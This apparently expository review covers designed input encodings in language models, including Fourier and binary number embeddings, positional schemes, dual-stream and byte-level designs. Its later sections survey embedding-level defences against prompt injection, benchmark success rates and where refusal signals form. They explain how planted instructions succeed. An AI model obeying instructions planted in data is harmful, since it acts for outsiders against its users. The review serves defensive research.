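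A more direct experiment would be to train two sparse models like Gao and colleagues' on the same code, one with `("` as a token and one whose tokenizer always separates quotation marks from brackets. The second model would first have to determine whether each quotation mark opens or closes a string, so we would expect its circuit to be larger.

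## Can an encoding be designed so that its values are readable?

The periodic patterns in ordinary number embeddings arise through training, so researchers have to search for them. A designer can instead fix part of the structure in advance, so that anyone can tell where a digit or a token's identity is stored. The designers discussed in this section mostly wanted accuracy or speed, and few tested what happens to that structure after the input layer.

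### A number written as angles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FoNE*, give every number a single token and calculate its embedding from a formula. Each digit gets its own circle, and the embedding stores the number's place on that circle as a cosine and a sine:

$$\phi(x, T) = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi x}{T}\right)$$

The period $T$ is 10 for the units, 100 for the tens and 1,000 for the hundreds, and smaller periods encode decimals. For 347 the formula gives six values.

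| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |
| 100 | 169.2° | −0.982 | 0.187 |
| 1,000 | 124.9° | −0.572 | 0.820 |

A reader can decode them by hand, starting with the smallest circle. Its ten digits lie 36 degrees apart, and 252/36 is 7, so the number ends in 7. On the next circle, the numbers ending in 7 also lie 36 degrees apart, and the one at 169.2 degrees is 47. On the largest circle, the number ending in 47 at 124.9 degrees is 347. Each step tolerates an error of almost 18 degrees. Using the largest circle alone would tolerate much less, because 347 and 348 are only 0.36 degrees apart on it.

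Storing the digits directly, as 3, 4 and 7, would be even easier to read. Zhou and colleagues tried this and reached at most 99.3 percent accuracy on six-digit decimal addition. The model rescales its vectors between layers, which makes 999 and 888 almost identical but leaves angles unchanged.

The model's output uses a slightly different code from its input. For each digit, the program takes two entries of the final vector and picks the best match among ten points spaced 36 degrees apart on a circle. The point for a tens digit of 4 is at 144 degrees. But in the input for 347, the tens pair is at 169.2 degrees because its angle also depends on the units digit, and that is closer to the point for 5, at 180 degrees. Even a model that only copied 347 would therefore have to recode the tens digit.

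Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to compare FoNE with two ordinary tokenizers.

| Number format | Tokens for the longest decimal | Decimal addition | Time per training round | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 3 min 18 s | 98.56% |
| Single digits | 7 | 99.85% | 11 min 48 s | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokens | 3 | 97.94% | 6 min 46 s | 8.05% |

The times are for decimal addition, where FoNE needed only 6,400 examples to reach 99 percent accuracy, a sixty-fourth of what the other formats needed. It did not harm language modeling. In a 117-million-parameter model trained on web text, perplexity on the words in passages with numbers was lower with FoNE (46.9) than with single digits (55.9). The main drawbacks are practical. A separate program has to find the numbers in a text, the designer has to fix the maximum number of digits, and 1,234 and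 1234 become the same input.

When Zhou and colleagues trained models with a period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52 percent, and the models confused digits such as 2 and 7, which share a point on the period-5 circle. This suggests that the network depends on the digits in the input code. Zhou and colleagues do not report probing or editing the intermediate layers.

### When the operation doesn't suit the code

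The way multiplication works gives good reason to expect recoding in those layers. According to *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager and colleagues, 2025), sines and cosines suit addition, which can be done by rotation, but offer no such shortcut for multiplication. The digits of a product depend on every digit of one number times every digit of the other, but each angle combines a digit with all the lower ones. Kreitner and colleagues conclude that a network must decode the angles into digits, multiply and carry, and then encode the result again. This conclusion is too strong, because their proof covers only two ways of doing the calculation and a network could also memorize the products of short numbers. But the prediction fits their experiments on numbers with up to 15 significant digits, in which a small GPT-2 model with FoNE learned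 addition but did poorly at multiplication and division. The high multiplication score in Zhou and colleagues' test was for much shorter numbers.

Kreitner and colleagues instead propose BitTokens, which store a number in the binary format that computers use, with one vector entry per bit. In binary, 347 is 101011011, or 1.01011011 × 2⁸. One entry holds the sign, eleven hold the exponent and 52 hold the digits after the point. Anyone can read a bit directly from the input. In the same experiments, models using BitTokens were near-perfect at comparisons and single arithmetic operations. Models using ordinary tokenizers did better at averaging several numbers, probably because writing the answer in several tokens gives the network several passes to compute it.

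Kreitner and colleagues propose that their results arise because networks can learn algorithms that work directly on the bits. But their main experiments score only the answers, so nobody knows whether the networks do this or convert the bits into something else.

In *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026) divide a number's vector into slots, one for each decimal place, and train the encoder together with small networks that add and multiply by reading digits from the slots. An encoder trained only to reproduce its input did not form such slots, so the readable layout depended on training the operations at the same time.

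They then placed the finished networks, with their weights frozen, inside the layers of a language model. On word problems with numbers of 14 to 20 digits, the model got 39.7 percent right with these networks on and 12.0 percent with them off. The other number designs lack such a test inside a language model. The test is still coarse, because it shows that the added networks help but not what the model's own layers do with the slots. Changing the digit in one slot and checking for a specific new answer would be more informative.

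### The value next to the digits

The value-aware representation of Dutulescu and colleagues keeps ordinary digit tokens and adds one token before each number. A small trained network $f$ computes the extra token's embedding from the number's value $x$, so the model receives 14 as a value token followed by a 1 and a 4. Because $f$ is learned, a researcher can't decode its output by hand the way they can decode a FoNE embedding.

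When the model is about to write a number, its value isn't available yet. The model therefore computes a substitute, $\mathrm{proj}(h)$, from its current vector $h$, and one part of the training loss pulls the substitute toward the true embedding:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = 1 - \cos\big(\mathrm{proj}(h),\, f(x)\big)$$

This is in effect a built-in probe for the number the model is about to write. A high cosine similarity doesn't guarantee the exact value, since the embeddings of nearby numbers such as 578 and 579 may be very close.

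Dutulescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on tasks with numbers of up to seven digits. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7 percent with digits alone to 72.0 or 72.4 percent, depending on the design of $f$. With the better design, accuracy rose from 24.5 to 36.7 percent on multiplication but fell from 7.6 to 5.1 percent on finding remainders. Each training example takes two passes through the network, which doubles the computation needed for training. The finished model doesn't need the second pass, but every number is one token longer.

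The paper reports no probes of later layers and no interventions. The model may rely on the value token, because its answers got worse when it was trained only on true embeddings and then had to work from its own substitutes. A simple, direct test would be to replace the substitute with $f(579)$ just before the model writes 578 and check whether it writes 579 instead.

### Positions counted within a number

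Abacus embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in 2024, encode a digit's place instead of the number's value. Each digit gets an extra vector for its position within its own number. When numbers are written with the ones digit first, the 7 in 743 and the 1 in 132 share the vector for the first place. The network can then match digits in the same column without working out where each number begins.

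McLeish and colleagues wanted a model to add numbers longer than any it had seen in training. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that they combined the embeddings with a transformer that applies the same layers repeatedly, and trained it on numbers of up to 20 digits. *Position as Probability* (2025), which compares such methods, reports that the model got 97.9 percent of 100-digit sums right.

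Other researchers marked places by writing a label next to each digit. Models trained this way on 40-digit sums got 99 percent of 100-digit sums right with a positional scheme called FIRE, and none with RoPE. Marking each digit's place is therefore not enough if the rest of the positional scheme fails on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues later replaced the digit embeddings in an Abacus model with FoNE vectors, which improved its accuracy on numbers of up to 50 digits after training on 10-digit numbers. FoNE usually represents each number as one token, which leaves no separate digit tokens to mark.

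All of these comparisons measure answers, so they don't show whether a network keeps the place vectors in its later layers or uses them once to line up the columns and then discards them.

### Separate streams for tokens and context

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the residual stream into two vectors:

$$x_l = t_l + c_l$$

The token stream $t_l$ starts as the token's embedding, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $c_l$ starts at zero, and only the feed-forward networks add to it. Attention computes how much weight to give each position from the sum of the two streams, but it copies content only from the token stream. Kerce and Fox also limit how attention heads exchange information. In the version they recommend, one head can pass its output to another only after multiplying it by a single number, so a small table of these numbers describes all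 the exchange between heads.

| Change to the design | Loss before | Loss after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two streams instead of one | 2.58 | 2.67 | about 3% |
| Heads exchange information through single weights | 2.42 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| No exchange between heads, in attention or feed-forward networks | 2.42 | 2.62 | about 8% |

Kerce and Fox report that the recommended design raises loss by 2.5 percent, but they compare it with a baseline that already has two streams. If the increase from using two streams is added to this one, the full design's loss is about 6 percent higher than an ordinary transformer's. Their models had at most 29 million parameters and were trained on school materials, so the increase could be quite different in a large model trained on varied text.

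This design has been tested by intervening on trained models. Setting the token stream to zero raised the loss by 36 percent, and doing the same to the context stream raised it by 9.5 percent. The model evidently needs both, but these results don't show that each stream contains only what its name suggests. Attention adds information from other positions to the token stream, and context determines which positions it draws from, so after a few layers the token stream is no longer a record of one token.

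In another variant, Kerce and Fox freeze the token stream, so the original embedding stays available in every layer. Freezing adds no further loss (the loss is 2.66). But everything the model computes then accumulates in the context stream, so a researcher would have to look there for a carry or a count. Kerce and Fox don't report recovering any such quantity from either stream and changing it.

### Bytes and learned boundaries

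Byte-level models read a text's bytes directly, without a tokenizer. Some of them learn how to group the bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), as *KazByte* (2026) describes it, a small language model predicts each byte from the ones before it, and a new group begins wherever the entropy of the prediction exceeds a threshold. The first letter of a word is usually harder to predict than the last few, so groups tend to begin where words do. A small encoder turns each group into one vector, a large transformer processes these vectors, and a small decoder predicts the bytes.

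H-Net learns where to place boundaries as it trains the rest of the model. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025) reports that a version with one level of grouping places most boundaries at spaces, and that a version with two levels also places some at the first few letters of each word. Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from an Olmo model, places its boundaries almost exactly where the Olmo tokenizer would, according to *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026).

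The boundaries themselves are easy to inspect, since the model makes an explicit yes-or-no decision at each byte, but they can be misread. *SOMBRERO* (2026) explains that in H-Net, a boundary at a space gives the model extra computation for the next character, the first letter of the new word, and doesn't mean that the space was hard to predict.

Knowing where a group begins doesn't reveal what its vector contains, and there is very little evidence about the contents. No study seems to have probed or patched the internal vectors of BLT or H-Net. There is reason to expect that converted models like Bolmo are no easier to read than the originals. *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* notes that replacing a model's embeddings with a byte interface preserves its abilities, because these lie in the deeper layers. If conversion preserves those layers, it probably also preserves whatever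 made them hard to read.

The closest evidence comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tested a plain billion-parameter byte-level transformer, with no mechanism for grouping bytes, on copying strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position for several letters in a row. It had apparently gathered each word at one position, much as tokenized models gather a word's fragments at the position of the last fragment.

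Wang and colleagues then divided the text into groups of about four bytes, using a smaller byte model to choose the boundaries, and replaced the vectors in each group with their average across a range of layers. Performance stayed close to normal when they did this in layers 21 to 27 of 28, but dropped when they did it earlier. The same treatment harmed an otherwise similar subword model in almost every range of layers.

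So the late layers of the byte model can work with one vector per group. The contrast with the subword model is harder to interpret, because an average over four subword tokens may cover several words, while an average over four bytes covers at most one short word. Performance could also have held up because layers 21 to 27 contribute little to these tasks, which could be tested by skipping them. The experiment also didn't show what any of the averaged vectors represent.

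Whether bytes make a model easier to read therefore depends on what a researcher is looking for. Byte input includes spelling, which helped the byte model get 99.6 percent of word-manipulation tasks right, compared with 76.4 percent for the subword model. Whole words are harder to find, because the network has to build all of them from bytes, including common ones that a tokenizer would supply as single tokens. Subword models also predicted text better for the same amount of training computation.

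### Following a digit past the input

A probe could succeed in a later layer even if the network no longer uses the designed code. The six values for 347, for example, could remain in the residual stream at layer 10 when nothing has used them since layer 2. For the same reason, a linear probe would also find the last digit in an untrained network.

Designed codes make interventions easier because the researcher knows which entries to change. In a FoNE model given 347 + 231, a researcher could rotate only the first number's period-10 pair by 36 degrees, which changes its units digit from 7 to 8. If the network takes the units digit from that pair, it should answer 579 instead of 578. Repeating the edit one layer later each time would show where the rotation stops changing the answer. By that layer, the network has already copied the digit elsewhere or converted it into another form, so the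 search for that form would have to begin there.

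## Can marking instructions and data in the embedding make safety easier to inspect?

A designer can fix how the embedding marks a token's role, just as a designed number code fixes where a digit sits in the embedding. Many applications combine text from several sources in one prompt. An email assistant, for example, receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the emails. The model should carry out the request but treat the emails only as data, even if one contains a sentence such as "Reply by Friday". Researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants an instruction in the data so that the model will obey it.

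The embedding table can't distinguish instructions from data, because it has one row per token. The word "reply" gets the same vector in the user's request as in an email. Chat models use a template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where each party's text begins and ends, but the words between the markers are not themselves marked. The model has to infer from context which block each word belongs to, and learn in training to treat the word accordingly.

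Models often learn to identify instructions by a shortcut rather than by role markers. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on examples where the system message set a task and the user's message was text to process. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the output hardly changed, so the model had been recognizing instructions by the type of task. Adding swapped examples to the training data removed this shortcut, but the model then treated the text nearest the start of the prompt as the instruction. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, likewise find that a model's internal representation of a text's role depends more on the text's style than on its role marker.

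As one remedy, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a gap of 512 in the position numbers between the system message and the user's message. Under RoPE, this adds 512 steps of rotation between any token in one message and any token in the other, and leaves distances within each message unchanged. The share of correct responses rose from 33 to 62 percent on one test set but fell from 90 to 85 percent on another.

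### An offset or a quarter turn

A more direct approach is to change the embeddings themselves. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a learned vector for the role to the embedding of each token:

$$x_i = E[t_i] + S[h_i]$$

Here $t_i$ is the token and $h_i$ is its role, which can be system instruction, user instruction, data or the model's own output. The table $S$ has four rows, so it adds very few parameters. The idea comes from BERT, a 2018 language model that used the same method to mark which of two text segments each token came from.

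Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a rotation instead of an offset. Instruction tokens keep their ordinary embeddings. For data tokens, the program splits the embedding into pairs of entries and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(x_1, x_2) \mapsto (-x_2,\ x_1)$$

Suppose the embedding of "reply" had only two entries, 3 and 1. In an instruction, the model would receive (3, 1). In an email, which is data, it would receive the same vector rotated by 90 degrees, (−1, 3). If another word has the embedding (2, 2), its dot product with "reply" is 6 + 2 = 8. When both words are data, their vectors are (−1, 3) and (−2, 2), and the dot product is still 2 + 6 = 8. The rotation therefore preserves the relations among data tokens that the model learned in pretraining, and it adds no parameters.

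ASIDE, unlike RoPE, rotates only the embeddings, and it uses the same angle at every position. Of the eight angles between 22.5 and 180 degrees tested on Qwen3 8B, 90 degrees separated instructions from data best.

In both methods, the application supplies the role. The author of an email can't undo the rotation, because the application labels every email as data, whatever it contains.

### What probes and interventions found

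Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of each of six pretrained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. One version was ordinary, one had the learned offset and one had the rotation. They trained all three on about 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, without any special training against injection. The ordinary version also received markers and a prompt that explained which text was instructions and which was data.

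The researchers then trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. In half of the test prompts, the data was worded as an instruction, so the probes couldn't rely on wording. With the rotation, the probes were 100 percent accurate on the embeddings, before the first layer. In the ordinary model, they could separate the roles reliably only after several layers.

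The perfect score on the embeddings is expected, since the designers put the information there. Rotation alone doesn't guarantee it, though. If a vocabulary had just four embeddings, (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), a quarter turn would map each onto another, and no probe could recover the role from a single vector. Real embeddings have thousands of entries, which makes such a coincidence very unlikely. The results from later layers are more informative, because training could have erased the mark. With the rotation, the probes stayed more accurate than in the other versions throughout the network. With the offset, they also started at 100 percent but later fell to about the ordinary model's level.

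In a second test, the researchers trained a classifier on vectors from layer 15 to find a direction for "this text is an instruction". They applied it to 1,000 prompts with an unrelated instruction inserted into the data. The table shows how often the direction was active where it shouldn't have been.

| Tokens | Ordinary model | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| All data tokens | 12% | 5% |
| Tokens of the inserted instruction | 39% | 15% |

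This improvement may come partly from how the classifier was trained. In the rotated model, its examples of ordinary text were rotated and its examples of instructions were not, so it could learn to detect the rotation itself. In the ordinary model, it could use only the wording. A fairer comparison would train the classifier on text with a single label and then test whether changing only the label changes its output. The direction was also still active on 15 percent of the inserted tokens, although their embeddings marked all of them as data.

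The best evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers gave only the inserted words their unrotated embeddings and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. The model then followed the inserted instructions almost twice as often. This result was not guaranteed, since the model could have learned to ignore the rotation. At least at the input, the computation meets both parts of the standard for readability, because the role is known and changing it shifts the output in the predicted direction.

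The inserted text may instead have attracted attention only because it was unusual, since the data never contained a stretch of unrotated words during training. Rotating a genuine instruction and checking whether the model follows it less often would help rule this out.

Later layers could still recode the mark, as with designed number codes. Zverev and colleagues compared the vectors of a rotated model and an ordinary one at the last token of the prompt. The cosine similarity started near 0, rose to 0.8 by layer 8 and ended around 0.7. When the mark was an offset instead of a rotation, it rose above 0.9. They conclude that the model does not unlearn the rotation, but a similarity of 0.8 is an angle of only 37 degrees, so the early layers seem to remove much of the difference. Two ordinary models trained separately would also differ somewhat, and without that comparison it is hard to tell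 how much of the remaining gap the rotation causes.

### Effects on behavior

To measure separation, the researchers inserted an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or into the data, where it should not. The score is the percentage of insertions that the model doesn't follow in the data, counting only those it follows among the instructions.

| Model | Ordinary | Offset | Rotation |
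|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7 | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 62.2 | 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8 | 41.9 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3 | 34.7 | 71.4 |

The rotation improved the score in all six models, but the offset did not improve it consistently. The largest gain, 44 points, was in Mistral 7B. With the rotation, however, that model followed only 25 percent of the added instructions where it should have, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary version. Its score therefore rests on fewer cases. Zverev and colleagues attribute the drop to an unreliable measure, because Mistral with the rotation did slightly better on a general test of instruction following. Llama 3.1 8B also followed fewer of the added instructions with the rotation, 63 percent instead of 70, and did slightly worse on the general test.

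They also ran eight sets of injection tests. The table gives the percentage of injections that succeeded, averaged over the six models, so lower is better.

| Test set | Ordinary | Offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |
| StruQ, in-domain | 45.6 | 46.2 | 28.1 |
| StruQ, out-of-domain | 45.0 | 50.8 | 36.0 |
| TensorTrust | 45.2 | 46.9 | 36.6 |
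| Gandalf | 56.1 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Purple | 73.1 | 75.4 | 70.3 |
| RuLES | 72.1 | 75.3 | 72.1 |

Results for individual models differed widely from the averages. On the out-of-domain StruQ tests, nearly all of the gain came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the average for the other four models fell only from about 50 to 49 percent. On RuLES, the rotation made no difference on average, but Llama 3.1 8B got worse, with its rate rising from 66 to 78 percent. Llama 2 7B did worse on Gandalf and on the out-of-domain StruQ tests, and Llama 2 13B did worse on Purple and on the BIPIA code tests.

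The offset's poor results conflict with those of Wu and colleagues, who found that it raised Llama 2 13B's average resistance on the in-domain StruQ tests from 51 to 66 percent. When Zverev and colleagues ran their version of the experiment, the same model improved only from 54.7 to 55.8 percent. The two groups used different versions of the training data and chose their training settings differently, so the benefit of an offset seems to depend on such details. The rotation could be similarly sensitive when other groups test it.

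### Longer conversations and larger models

The experiments with the offset and the rotation used only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the prompt also contains the model's earlier answers, which may quote or summarize the data. In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) give each token one of four source labels: the operator's instructions, the model's own earlier text, the user's text and other trusted content, or untrusted external content. They add a learned offset for each source, as Wu and colleagues do, but argue that the offset alone isn't enough because the model rescales its vectors between layers, which can dilute the mark.

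They therefore also add a number to every attention score, in every layer:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + B_{r_i, r_j}$$

The first term is the usual attention score, scaled by the number of entries $d_k$ in each vector. The second term depends only on the sources $r_i$ and $r_j$ of the two tokens. Before the final stage of training, the researchers set $B$ to a strongly negative value wherever the model's or the user's tokens attend to untrusted ones. A value of −5, for example, multiplies the attention weight by about 0.007 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1.

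This part of the design is unusually easy to inspect because all layers and heads share the same table of 16 numbers. A researcher can look up how strongly the model discounts each source, but the table doesn't show what the model does with the information that still gets through.

Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates near zero on four sets of injection tests, compared with 17 to 33 percent for the unprotected Llama 3 8B, and about the same general ability as the original model. But their training examples make the problem easier than it would be in practice, because they label only the inserted instruction as untrusted and the surrounding text as trusted. In a real application, the developer knows that an email came from outside, but not which of its sentences someone planted. If the developer labels the whole email as untrusted, the same suppression could make it hard for the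 model to read.

Their training data included many conversations with several turns, but the tests use separate tasks, so they provide little evidence about long conversations. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) lets the learned offset vary from token to token. *IHDec* (2026) addresses conversations with several turns by changing how the model chooses its output rather than changing its embeddings. The largest model in the offset, rotation and source-label experiments has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

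### The argument that separation can't be perfect

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee that an ordinary model is protected from prompt injection. Their security property requires the model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, to stay the same whenever someone rewrites the untrusted text without changing its meaning.

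The argument begins with the difficulty of recovering a vector's source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, even the best possible classifier has the error rate

$$P_e = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of vectors. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical, so a distance of 0.9 means an error rate of 5 percent. Ordinary embeddings do overlap. With three common tokenizers, between 62 and 82 percent of the distinct tokens in a collection of system prompts also appeared in users' messages.

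Untrusted text must be able to influence the positions where the model makes its decisions, because otherwise the model couldn't answer questions about that text. Training also covers only a finite number of the endless ways to reword a text, so correct decisions on the training examples can't guarantee correct decisions on all the others.

Pant and colleagues' weakest assumption is that the vectors for instructions and data overlap inside the network. Overlapping embeddings don't guarantee this, since attention can bring in information from the markers. They support the assumption with measurements from Llama 3.1 8B. On a measure of how much two distributions differ, system prompts and user messages scored 0.61 at the embeddings, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at layer 31. But a moderate score doesn't establish overlap. The even and odd numbers up to 1,000 have no members in common, yet they would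 score as nearly identical on a smooth measure of this kind. The system prompts and user messages also contained different texts, so the scores reflect differences in content as well as role.

The security property doesn't quite capture resistance to prompt injection either. A model that obeyed every planted instruction would satisfy it, as would a model that refused everything, because rewording the instruction would never change the decision. The argument therefore shows that success on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee success on others, which is true of almost anything a network learns, but not that every ordinary model must fail. In Pant and colleagues' own small test, neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Mistral 7B carried out any of the planted requests.

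They exempt models in which outsiders can't forge the source marks and every layer preserves them, and they name ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE meets only the first condition. Outsiders can't change the rotation, and the same word has different embeddings as an instruction and as data, so the argument about overlapping embeddings doesn't apply. But nothing protects the mark after the embedding layer. Data still influences the model's decisions through attention, and the model still learns how to treat rotated text from a finite set of examples. Some injection attacks still succeeded in the tests, which confirms that ASIDE provides no guarantee.

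The source labels of Zhang and colleagues do act in every layer, but they only weaken attention to untrusted text. The argument wouldn't apply if the labels blocked that attention completely, but then the model couldn't read its data. Pant and colleagues also exempt systems in which separate software decides whether the model may use a tool. That software can enforce its rules even if the model has confused the two roles.

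### Where refusals form

A role mark makes one input to a safety decision easier to find. Several studies suggest that the decision itself also happens in a predictable place, at the template tokens between the user's message and the model's answer. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that models' safety decisions rely too heavily on information collected there. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that linear probes can easily detect a safety signal at the tokens introducing the assistant's turn in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. The signal was much clearer at these tokens than at the words of the answer.

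These tokens come after the whole request, like the "=" sign in a sum. They are the same in every prompt, so differences between their vectors must come from the rest of the text. If a probe for refusal succeeds at the last of these tokens, that is partly expected, because that token's vector determines the first word of the answer and many refusals begin the same way.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides stronger evidence by comparing vectors at two positions. Those at the last token of the user's instruction mainly encode whether the request is harmful, while those at the last template token mainly encode whether the model will refuse. Models refused harmful requests much less often without the template tokens after the instruction. Adding the harmfulness direction to a model's vectors made it treat harmless requests as harmful, but adding the refusal direction tended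 to produce refusals without changing the model's assessment of the request.

An auditor who probes only the template tokens might therefore learn that a model is about to comply, but not whether it represents the request as harmful. Designers choose the template, so they could keep a fixed token at each of the two positions for monitoring. ASIDE gives all template tokens instruction embeddings, so the rotation itself doesn't change them.

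### What an application knows in advance

An encoding can only mark information that is available before the model runs. An application can track which text came from its developer, the user, a website or another program, and which text the model wrote earlier, so it can mark all of these sources reliably.

A token's role as instruction or data is less certain, because it depends on a decision about how to treat each source. If a user pastes an email into a chat and adds a question, the same message contains both instruction and data. If a user asks a model to follow the steps in a file, text from an external source becomes a legitimate instruction. Zverev and colleagues limit their method to applications where each token's role is known in advance.

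An application can't directly mark a user's intent in the embedding, because two people can send the same words for different reasons. It could encode a classifier's guess about intent, but the mark would repeat the classifier's mistakes. It also can't mark in the prompt whether an answer is honest, because the model hasn't written the answer yet. It could label the model's earlier answers as the model's own, but the label wouldn't show whether they were true. To detect intent and honesty, researchers still depend on probes and features that they have to find after training, and whose labels may not hold in other languages.

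Role marks can still help with that search, because they let researchers change a text's role without changing its words. In an ASIDE model, a researcher could switch one sentence's label from data to instruction and measure how the vector at the last template token changes. The researcher could then copy only that change into a run with the original label to test whether the model uses it to decide what to do.
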